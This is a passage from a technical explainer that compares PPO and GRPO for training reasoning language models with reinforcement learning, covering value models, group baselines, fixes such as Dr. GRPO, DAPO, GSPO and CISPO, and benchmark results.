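| Reference model | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | No | When there is no KL penalty |
| Reward model | Scores the solutions | Usually no | When a program checks the answers |

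Training a model takes far more memory than running it, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for each parameter. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate that training a value model with 7 billion parameters takes 112 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter, which roughly doubles PPO's memory use.

### Why the value model predicts poorly

A long chain of thought may contradict itself. In the sum of primes, a reasoner might write 17 + 11 = 27 and correct it to 28 two lines later. The chance of success after the wrong line depends on how often this reasoner corrects such mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* gives such revisions as a reason why the final reward becomes harder to predict from a partial solution as solutions grow longer. The reasoner also changes during training, so the value model's predictions have to change with it.

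Value models had trouble even with short solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues, who limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, estimated the true chance of success at each step by having the reasoner finish the solution 256 times. The value model's predictions came within 0.05 of this estimate at most 65% of the time. For most of training, it picked the best of five sampled next steps about as often as random guessing would. Yet it explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, a standard measure by which it looked well trained. It had probably learned which problems and solutions tended to end in success, but not which steps made success more likely.

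In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in longer solutions. In one example, the reasoner correctly writes that $\sin^2 x = 0$ but then wrongly concludes that the only solution is $x = 0$. The estimated chance of success drops by 0.99, but the value model predicts a rise of 0.04. Over a training run, the value model's accuracy at predicting whether the chance would rise or fall went from 50.3% to 45.9%, about as good as guessing. Noise in the estimates could explain some of this, since many steps hardly change the chance of success. However, in a separate test with the reasoner held fixed, counting only changes that stood out from the noise raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

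PPO can still work with a value model like this if $\lambda$ is at or near 1. The verifier's reward then determines whether a solution's tokens become more or less likely, and the value model mainly adjusts for how hard the problem is. It provides little of the token-by-token credit that is supposed to justify training it.

### Sampling the values instead

Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value model with direct measurement. VinePPO splits each solution into steps. At the start of each step it has the current reasoner finish the solution $K$ times, and it uses the fraction of correct endings as the value:

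$$
\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)
$$

where $\eta_k$ is the $k$-th continuation. The advantage of a step is the change in this value from its start to its end, and every token in the step receives it. The estimate is unbiased for any $K$, and the default was 9.

Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster with the larger model and 3 times faster with the smaller. Because the two methods differ only in how they estimate values, this is good evidence that better credit for individual steps helps. But the method scales badly to long chains of thought. For a solution with 100 steps and 10,000 tokens, sampling nine continuations from each step would add 900 samples. If these averaged 5,000 tokens,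 assigning credit within that one solution would take 4.5 million tokens.

### Repairing the value model

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance kept the value model and investigated why PPO failed on long solutions. In their runs, the reasoner's answers became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too. They trace this to the common practice of starting the value model from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it serves as a value model, its predictions rise as the text nears completion, whatever the text contains. The temporal-difference errors are then mostly positive, and summing them gives the earliest tokens the largest advantages. The reasoner learns to favour those tokens, so its solutions get shorter.

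VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. First, it pretrains the value model before any reinforcement learning, by holding the reasoner fixed, sampling solutions from it, and training the value model on the actual rewards. Second, it uses separate settings of $\lambda$, with 1.0 for the value model's training targets and 0.95 or 0.99 for the reasoner's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on the AIME and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. The paper's headline figure of 49% comes from a 16,000-token context, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.6%.

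*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, makes the reasoner's $\lambda$ depend on the solution's length $l$:

$$
\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}
$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a solution of 1,000 tokens gets $\lambda = 0.98$ and one of 10,000 gets 0.998. In the longer solution, the final error reaches a token 100 steps earlier with a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.006. The weight still falls to almost zero by the start of the solution, so the early tokens depend on what the value model has learned from complete rewards.

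VAPO adds four other changes to PPO. It widens the upper clip limit to 1.28, which gives rare tokens more room to grow, since a token with a probability of 1% otherwise gets no further push beyond 1.2%. It weights all tokens in a batch equally, so that long solutions count for more. It also adds an SFT loss on the correct solutions and samples each problem 16 times instead of once. The ByteDance team removed each change in turn from the full method, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

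| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| Without the SFT loss on correct solutions | 54 |
| Without equal weights for all tokens | 53 |
| Without the wider clip limit | 46 |
| Without the length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ settings | 33 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Plain PPO | 5 |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each drop of five to seven points amounts to about two problems and could be partly due to chance. The two largest drops come from changes to how the value model learns.

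### Plain PPO with different settings

Hu and colleagues reached 48.1% on the 2024 AIME without value pretraining or a special $\lambda$ schedule. They applied PPO directly to the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 otherwise. They call their algorithm "vanilla PPO", but it differs from the plain PPO that scored 5% in the ByteDance experiments. That baseline used $\lambda = 0.95$ and started its value model from a reward model, whereas Hu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and started theirs from the base language model, with a randomly initialised output layer. They also drew 64 solutions to each problem and finished with extra training on about 13,000 problems that the model usually failed. The early failures therefore seem to have come more from inherited settings than from PPO itself.

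The best $\lambda$ for the reasoner remains unclear. Yuan and colleagues kept the value model's $\lambda$ at 1.0 and varied only the reasoner's. AIME accuracy was 41.9% at 0.99 but 29.4% at 1.0, the setting that worked best for Hu and colleagues. The two projects used different data and value models, and their updates probably differed in noise. Any of these differences could shift the best $\lambda$.

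### Value models in 2026

Several groups have since redesigned the value model itself. Wang and colleagues start from a consequence of Bayes' rule. If $V(s_t)$ is the true chance of success, then writing one more token changes its log-odds by

$$
\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{\Pr(o_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(o_t \mid s_t, R=0)}
$$

For example, if the chance of success is 50% and the next token is three times as common in solutions that succeed as in those that fail, the chance rises to 75%. An ordinary value model predicts each value separately, while the paper's model outputs a change for every token, adds up the changes, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the same final rewards and needs no extra samples.

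This raised average mathematics scores by 7.0 points over PPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. The value model's accuracy at predicting rises and falls improved much less, from 50.7% to 52.7% with the same loss function. Small improvements could add up over thousands of tokens, but the new design may also help in some other way.

*Start Classifying* (2026) has the value model choose among ranges of values by classification instead of predicting one number by regression. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) lets the value model write out its reasoning before scoring the likelihood of success from 0 to 10. This gives it more computation for a hard prediction, but generating text at many points in every solution would take a lot of compute.

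*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) instead attributes PPO's instability to how the reasoner is updated, and reports that the instability lessens when each update is small and has low variance. Its experiment takes a value model from an ordinary PPO run, freezes it, calibrates its predictions, and uses them as the only reward for further training. With solutions of up to 5,120 tokens, this matched PPO with a verifier. The method still needs a verifier to train the value model, but the value model can then score unfinished solutions about as accurately as finished ones, so further training doesn't have to wait for the longest solutions to finish. A value model can be good enough for this and still fail the tests of Wang and colleagues, because telling likely successes from likely failures is easier than identifying which step made a solution succeed or fail.

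## How does GRPO do without a value model, and what had to be corrected?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the reasoner attempt each problem several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, so it doesn't need PPO's value model. Shao and colleagues dropped the value model because it uses extra memory and is hard to train from a score that arrives only at the last token.

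### One GRPO step

1. The reasoner writes a group of $G$ solutions, $o_1, \dots, o_G$, to one problem, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The verifier gives each solution a reward $R_i$.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar{R}$, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_R$:

$$
\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}
$$

4. Every token of solution $o_i$ receives the advantage $\hat{A}_i$.
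5. The program updates the reasoner with PPO's clipped objective and a KL penalty.

Suppose the reasoner writes eight solutions and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (With the sample standard deviation, the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54.) If all eight solutions are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the verifier's scores add nothing to the update.

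GRPO does not assign credit within a solution, so a good first step in a wrong solution gets the same advantage of −0.58 as the mistake that ruined it. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, PPO would compute the same advantage at $\lambda = 1$ if its value model predicted the group's mean reward at every token.

The full objective is

$$
J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} J_i\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)
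$$

where $J_i$ is the part contributed by solution $o_i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling, and $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$
D_{i,t} = x - \log x - 1
$$

Here $x$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the reasoner. The estimate is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. For a token with probability 0.4 under the reasoner and 0.2 under the reference model, it is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. Shao and colleagues put the penalty in the loss rather than the reward to keep it out of the advantage calculation. The loss also averages the penalty over a solution's tokens, so a long solution doesn't accumulate a larger total penalty, as it can in PPO.

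### The 2024 experiment

Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT on mathematics. They trained it on about 144,000 questions, with 64 solutions per question, a limit of 1,024 tokens per solution and a KL coefficient of 0.04. A trained reward model scored the solutions, and in a separate experiment they retrained it as the reasoner changed. They made one update per batch, so the clip never took effect.

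Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems from Cobbe and colleagues, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, although the reinforcement learning used only English questions. These were strong results for an open model of that size in early 2024.

They also wrote a version for process rewards, in which a reward model scores every step. The program normalises each step's score $r_i^{(j)}$ against all step scores in the group, $\mathbf{R}$. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones:

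$$
\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j:\; \text{end}(j)\,\ge\, t} \frac{r_i^{(j)} - \text{mean}(\mathbf{R})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{R})}
$$

Here $\text{end}(j)$ is the position of the last token in step $j$. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this method did better than outcome rewards. Because the formula is a sum, the number of steps also affects the advantage. A solution with four steps at +0.5 each gives its first token an advantage of +2, while one with two such steps gives +1.

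### Length bias

In 2025, several groups traced problems in training to particular terms of the GRPO objective. One is the factor $1/|o_i|$, which spreads a solution's advantage over its tokens. In the example above, a wrong 1,000-token solution gets −0.00058 per token, and a wrong 10,000-token one gets a tenth of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. It also reinforces short correct answers more than long ones.

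In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced $|o_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum length, and removed the division by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using mathematics questions and a reward of 1 or 0. Under both methods, solutions grew longer as the reward rose. When progress slowed, GRPO's solutions kept growing but Dr. GRPO's did not. On test benchmarks, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter.

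Liu and colleagues suggest that the same bias may explain some of the growth in the length of solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Many readers took that growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues' own measurements give their suggestion limited support. The bias should lengthen wrong answers more than correct ones, but both grew roughly eightfold. Wrong answers averaged about 1,040 characters in the base model and 8,210 after training, while correct ones went from about 620 to 4,970. The comparison is imperfect because the trained model fails on different, harder questions, and the averages leave out solutions that reached the length limit.

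Other evidence also suggests that the extra length comes from wrong solutions. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model fine-tuned on both correct and incorrect solutions wrote longer outputs than one fine-tuned only on correct ones. But some results from the original formula hold despite the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat its comparison of training on correct solutions and training on wrong ones, and found the same trends.

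The problem is also older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, including Hu and colleagues' code, and found that all five had the same division by length, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

### Difficulty bias

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation is largest when the reasoner solves a problem half the time and shrinks towards zero for very easy or very hard problems, so the division enlarges the advantages most on those problems. The table shows the effect for groups of eight. The last two columns give the sum of the absolute values of all eight advantages.

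| Correct solutions | Advantage if correct (GRPO) | Advantage if wrong (GRPO) | Total, GRPO | Total, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 | 1.75 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 | 1.75 |

Under GRPO, half-solved problems get the largest total advantage, ignoring sign. A problem with one success in eight gets 66% of that total, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general rule that GRPO's step on a problem scales with the standard deviation of its rewards, and Dr. GRPO's with the square of that. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes GRPO's bias as giving very easy and very hard problems larger advantages than half-solved ones, but this is true only of the rare outcome in a group, such as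 a single success at +2.65.

GRPO's weighting is not clearly the worse one. The same paper simulated training on 6,000 problems, with starting difficulties drawn from the solve rates in a real mathematics dataset. GRPO progressed relatively faster on problems with very low or very high solve rates, and by the end it had raised the hardest quarter of problems to an average solve rate of 99%. However, each simulated problem had its own parameter, so progress on one could not affect another, whereas in a language model all problems share the same parameters. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because they removed both biases at once.

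### Leave-one-out REINFORCE

Without these two divisions, GRPO is nearly identical to an older method. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient that PPO builds on. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the baseline for each solution is the average reward of the others in its group. Kool and colleagues described this baseline in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. Liu and colleagues show that it differs from subtracting the group mean only by a constant factor:

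$$
\hat{A}_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big)
$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. If the baseline for each solution is the average reward of the other seven, a correct solution has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 0.857, and a wrong one has an advantage of −2/7, or −0.286. These are 8/7 times the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 that result from subtracting the average of all eight. A slightly different learning rate cancels this factor.

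Leaving a solution out of its own baseline guarantees an unbiased update, because the baseline then doesn't depend on that solution. The equation shows that including the solution only shrinks the update, by one eighth in a group of eight, without changing its average direction. When there is one update per batch, the clip has no effect, and Dr. GRPO and RLOO differ only in the scale of their updates.

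### Lost exploration and wasted groups

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, began with a failed attempt to replicate DeepSeek's results. Its researchers trained the base version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for reinforcement learning on the same model. The entropy of the reasoner's predictions, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly during training, and solutions to the same problem became nearly identical. GRPO works by comparing the solutions in a group, so the reasoner learns nothing from a group of identical ones.

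The researchers attribute the fall in entropy partly to the upper clip limit, which restricts how much a rare token's probability can increase but lets a token at 90% rise to near certainty. The tokens that reached the limit had an average probability below 20%. Raising the limit to 1.28, a change that VAPO also adopted, kept entropy higher. The researchers left the lower limit at 0.8 because relaxing it would let training reduce the probability of rare tokens to zero.

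Another problem is that groups with identical rewards produce no gradient, and they become more common as the reasoner improves. If it solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 solutions in a group will be correct about 44% of the time. DAPO discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this dynamic sampling requires extra generation. The DAPO paper argues that the longest solutions often determine generation time anyway, and reports that training reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

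Like VAPO, DAPO gives all tokens equal weight instead of first averaging within each solution. This addresses the length bias differently from Dr. GRPO. DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

The remaining changes concern solutions that run out of space. The usual practice is to score an unfinished solution as wrong, which can penalise sound reasoning for its length. DAPO first excluded such solutions from the loss. It then added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a solution of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. The researchers added the changes one after another:

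| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + excluding unfinished solutions | 36 |
| + higher upper clip limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50 |

The two largest gains, of eight and six points, come from choosing which solutions to train on. However, the size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, and the AIME has only 30 problems. DAPO passed DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps, but the step count doesn't include the groups that DAPO discarded.

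### Unstable ratios in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A small change in the parameters can send a token to different experts and change its probability sharply.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) found in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that after a single update to a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, about 10% of the experts active for the same text were different. The token ratios $\rho_{i,t}$ then fluctuated so much that GRPO training failed to converge. The team's earlier remedy, Routing Replay, stored the router's choices from sampling and reused them when computing the ratios. This worked but used extra memory and communication.

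Their new method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole solution:

$$
s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\log \rho_{i,t}\right)
$$

If one token in a 10,000-token solution doubles in probability and the rest stay the same, that token's GRPO ratio is 2, while the GSPO ratio is about 1.00007. GSPO therefore uses a narrow clip range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in the experiments, and clipping keeps or drops whole solutions instead of individual tokens.

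Zheng and colleagues argue that token ratios misuse importance sampling, the standard way to correct for text sampled from an older model, because they rely on a single sample at each position. Averaging over many solutions would still reduce that noise, so their objection concerns variance more than validity. GSPO's ratio isn't an exact correction either, since the exact one would omit the exponent $1/|o_i|$. The experiments support GSPO better than this argument does. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and, for the same compute, beat GRPO with Routing Replay on training reward, AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. The paper shows these results as curves for one model. Alibaba also used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

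*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, attributes the problem to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a change of direction in a chain of thought, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so the clip removed these tokens from the gradient after the first update. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so the tokens did not contribute to most of those updates. DAPO's higher limit helped less in this setting.

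MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, limits the weight of a token but never removes its gradient:

$$
J_{\text{CISPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat{A}_i \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]
$$

The symbol $\text{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that the program treats the weight as a fixed number when it differentiates. For a token with a ratio of 1.5, a positive advantage and an upper limit of 1.2, PPO's clip gives a gradient of zero, while CISPO gives the normal gradient times 1.2. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that CISPO adds some bias but lowers variance and keeps every token in the update.

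On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DAPO's mathematics data, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps. Like DAPO, CISPO uses dynamic sampling, a length penalty and averaging over all tokens, so the comparison between them mostly shows the effect of clipping, while the comparison with plain GRPO also reflects these other changes. The Qwen model is dense, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to mixture-of-experts models.

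The two explanations are hard to reconcile. MiniMax blames GRPO for dropping too many tokens, yet GSPO drops about a hundred times as many and still learns faster. Which tokens are dropped may matter more than how many. GRPO's clip drops individual tokens with unusual ratios, whereas GSPO drops whole solutions.

Some of the instability comes from the software rather than the algorithm. Developers generate solutions with one program and train with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. At MiniMax, this mismatch stopped the reward from growing until engineers computed the model's output layer at higher numerical precision.

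### What current open models use

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the version of GRPO that DeepSeek was using in December 2025. This version subtracts the group mean but no longer divides by the standard deviation, so it adopts one of Dr. GRPO's two corrections. It still divides by each solution's length, and it adds a length penalty to the reward for reasoning tasks.

It also keeps the KL penalty but corrects its estimate. The original penalty pushes a token's log-probability up with a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$. If a token has probability 0.5 under the reference model and 0.001 under the reasoner, that weight is 499. DeepSeek multiplies $D_{i,t}$ by the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, which changes the weight to $\rho_{i,t}\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$, or about 6.2 for the same token when the ratio is 1. For mathematics, DeepSeek found that a weak penalty or none can work better.

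Since its March 2025 version of V3, DeepSeek has dealt with shifting experts by forcing the model to use the same experts in training as in sampling. This resembles Routing Replay. For V3.2, DeepSeek also ignores a wrong solution once the reasoner has moved too far from the model that wrote it. It measures this distance by averaging $\log(\pi_{\text{old}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the solution's tokens, which gives the negative logarithm of GSPO's ratio.

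| Method | Divides by standard deviation | Averages the loss over | Ratio | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | Yes | Each solution | Per token, clipped | Yes |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant length | Per token, clipped | No |
| DAPO | Yes | All tokens in the group | Per token, higher upper limit | No |
| GSPO | Yes | Each solution | Per solution, clipped | Not part of the comparison |
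| CISPO | Yes | All tokens in the group | Per token, limited weight | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No | Each solution | Per token, clipped, some wrong solutions ignored | Yes, corrected |

The group mean is the only part of the original algorithm that all six versions share.

DeepSeek again used GRPO for *DeepSeek-V4*, with settings close to those of its earlier models. It varied the length penalty and the maximum context to train separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort. V3.2 had a later stage that used GRPO on all domains together. V4 replaced that stage with on-policy distillation, so GRPO now trains the specialists that serve as teachers, not the final model.

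*Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on the open model of that name from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a similar sequence of SFT, nine specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation. Such a pipeline doesn't require GRPO. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a loss that it names after Kimi, which has no clip:

$$
L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o \mid q)} - \big(R(o) - b(q)\big)\right)^2\right]
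$$

Here $b(q)$ is the baseline for the problem and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The loss turns the advantage into a target for the change in a solution's log-probability. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a baseline of 0.25, the target for a correct solution is a rise of 0.075, and the loss pushes the log-probability back down if it rises further.

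## Does it matter whether one uses PPO or GRPO?

PPO and GRPO differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward. PPO's baseline comes from a value model and can change with every token, while GRPO's is a group average that stays the same throughout a solution. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), methods without a value model are the practical default, and researchers still choose between the two families by informal heuristics. The configuration often matters more than the choice of algorithm. In direct comparisons, a badly configured PPO does much worse than GRPO, while a well-configured one roughly matches GRPO or beats it, usually by a few points.

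### Small models and close scores

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO fell well behind GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ but nearly matched it at $\lambda = 1.0$. The DeepSeek researchers conclude that PPO can perform comparably but takes more tuning and computing resources.

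A value between these two may work better. In *Le Critique*, a study from Mistral AI, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) compared $\lambda = 1$ with $\lambda = 0.999888$ on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and found that the lower value gave clearly higher rewards. They chose it so that the final reward keeps 40% of its weight 8,192 tokens earlier. DeepSeek's comparison may therefore have missed PPO's best setting.

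Two other studies trained small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, a paper mainly about dialogue-like passages in chains of thought, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 250 steps. The reward was 0.5665 with PPO and 0.5747 with GRPO, and a gap that small on one puzzle doesn't favour either algorithm.

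*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and then tested it on other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

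PPO and GRPO score about the same on GSM8K, which has about 1,300 test problems, giving each score a standard error of about 1.4 points. DAPO did better on two benchmarks, but the PPO and GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which standard DAPO doesn't have. Test settings can also change scores by far more than any of these differences. In the same paper, raising the token limit for another small model from 2,500 to 16,000 increased its score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 52.2 to 73.4.

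### One base model, eight results

Several groups trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning and tested it on the 2024 AIME. Their results let us compare the spread in scores within the PPO and GRPO families with the gap between the two.

| Algorithm | Source of the result | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, $\lambda = 0.95$ | *VAPO*'s baseline | 5 |
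| GRPO | *DAPO*'s baseline | 30 |
| GRPO | Yuan and colleagues | 38.9 |
| GRPO | The DeepSeek-R1 supplement | 47.0 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | Hu and colleagues | 48.1 |
| PPO with a pretrained value model (VC-PPO) | Yuan and colleagues | 48.8 |
| GRPO with five changes (DAPO) | *DAPO* | 50 |
| PPO with a pretrained value model and other changes (VAPO) | *VAPO* | 60 |

Scores range from 5% to 60% for PPO and from 30% to 50% for GRPO. PPO has the best result, by a margin of three of the exam's 30 problems. These projects used different training data and solution lengths, so the ranking of neighbouring rows means little.

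Yuan and colleagues obtained both results under the same experimental settings, with a context of 16,000 tokens. Their version of PPO scored 9.9 points higher than GRPO on the AIME but about the same on a science benchmark (48.8 against 49.4) and on programming problems (12.8 against 12.6). Most of the training data was mathematical, including all the earlier AIME competitions, so the advantage may be specific to that kind of problem. Their GRPO baseline was also the DeepSeek-R1 version, which lacked the corrections that later raised GRPO's score to 50% on this model.

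In their experiments with an 8,000-token context, changing the reasoner's $\lambda$ from 0.99 to 1.0 was enough to reverse the ranking of PPO and GRPO. PPO with a pretrained value model scored 41.9% with $\lambda$ at 0.99 and 29.4% with $\lambda$ at 1.0, while GRPO scored 35.8%. A researcher who had tried only one of these settings could have reported a clear win for either algorithm.

### Changing the baseline and little else

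In the largest controlled comparison, *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained four models with up to 397 billion parameters, once with a value model and once with a group average as the baseline. Both runs of each model used the same starting model, training data and CISPO loss. Both also sampled several solutions to each problem and discarded groups that were all correct or all wrong. Neither run used PPO's own clip, so strictly speaking this compares a value model with a group average.

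| Model | Benchmarks averaged | Group baseline | Value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 5 | 42.7 | 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 3 | 29.5 | 31.4 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 7 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-397B | 5 | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Using a value model gave the best results on every benchmark for the two large models. The group baseline was strong, since it included most of the known corrections to GRPO and, for the large models, an extra method for controlling entropy.

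Part of the gain for the 35-billion-parameter model came from choosing better problems. Before any solution exists, the value model's prediction already estimates how likely the reasoner is to succeed. The researchers combined this estimate, $p_c$, with the problem's record of $S$ successes in $N$ attempts:

$$
\hat{p} = \frac{S + n_c\, p_c}{N + n_c}, \qquad a = a_{\min} + (1 - a_{\min})\,4\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})
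$$

Here $n_c$ sets how many attempts the value model's prediction counts as, and $a$ is the probability of using the problem. Suppose the value model predicts 80%, the reasoner has succeeded once in four attempts, and $n_c = 4$. Then $\hat{p}$ is 0.525 and the program almost certainly uses the problem. At $\hat{p} = 0.95$, the probability would be only 19% plus a small amount from $a_{\min}$. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 when problems were drawn uniformly, so problem selection accounts for about 1.5 of the 4.1 points. The 397-billion-parameter model trained without this selection, so its 2.2-point gain must have another source, most likely the token-level advantages.

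Shen and colleagues also trained with one solution per problem. GRPO cannot do this, because the average of a single reward is that reward, so the advantage is always zero. They compared the value model with two methods that subtract the average reward of the whole batch. This average ignores the difficulty of each problem, so failing an easy problem counts no more than failing a hard one. On the 35-billion-parameter model, the two methods peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined, while training with the value model reached 80.9 and kept most of its gains. On R1-Distill-1.5B, however, one of the two methods scored 30.4, compared with 29.8 for the value model.

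The single-solution run scored 80.9 and the grouped run 80.5, but the first trained on 8,192 solutions per batch and the second on 4,096. The grouped run also generated solutions that it then discarded, so the difference in total generation was smaller than the batch sizes suggest. In a separate experiment with 4,096 single solutions per batch, training with the value model reached only 76.9.

### What each algorithm costs

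A value model roughly doubles the memory needed for training and also slows it down. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, each update of the reasoner took 27–40% longer with a value model. They compared the methods after equal numbers of updates, but 1,200 updates with a value model take as long as about 1,520 to 1,680 with the group baseline. Their results therefore don't show which method is better for a fixed amount of training time.

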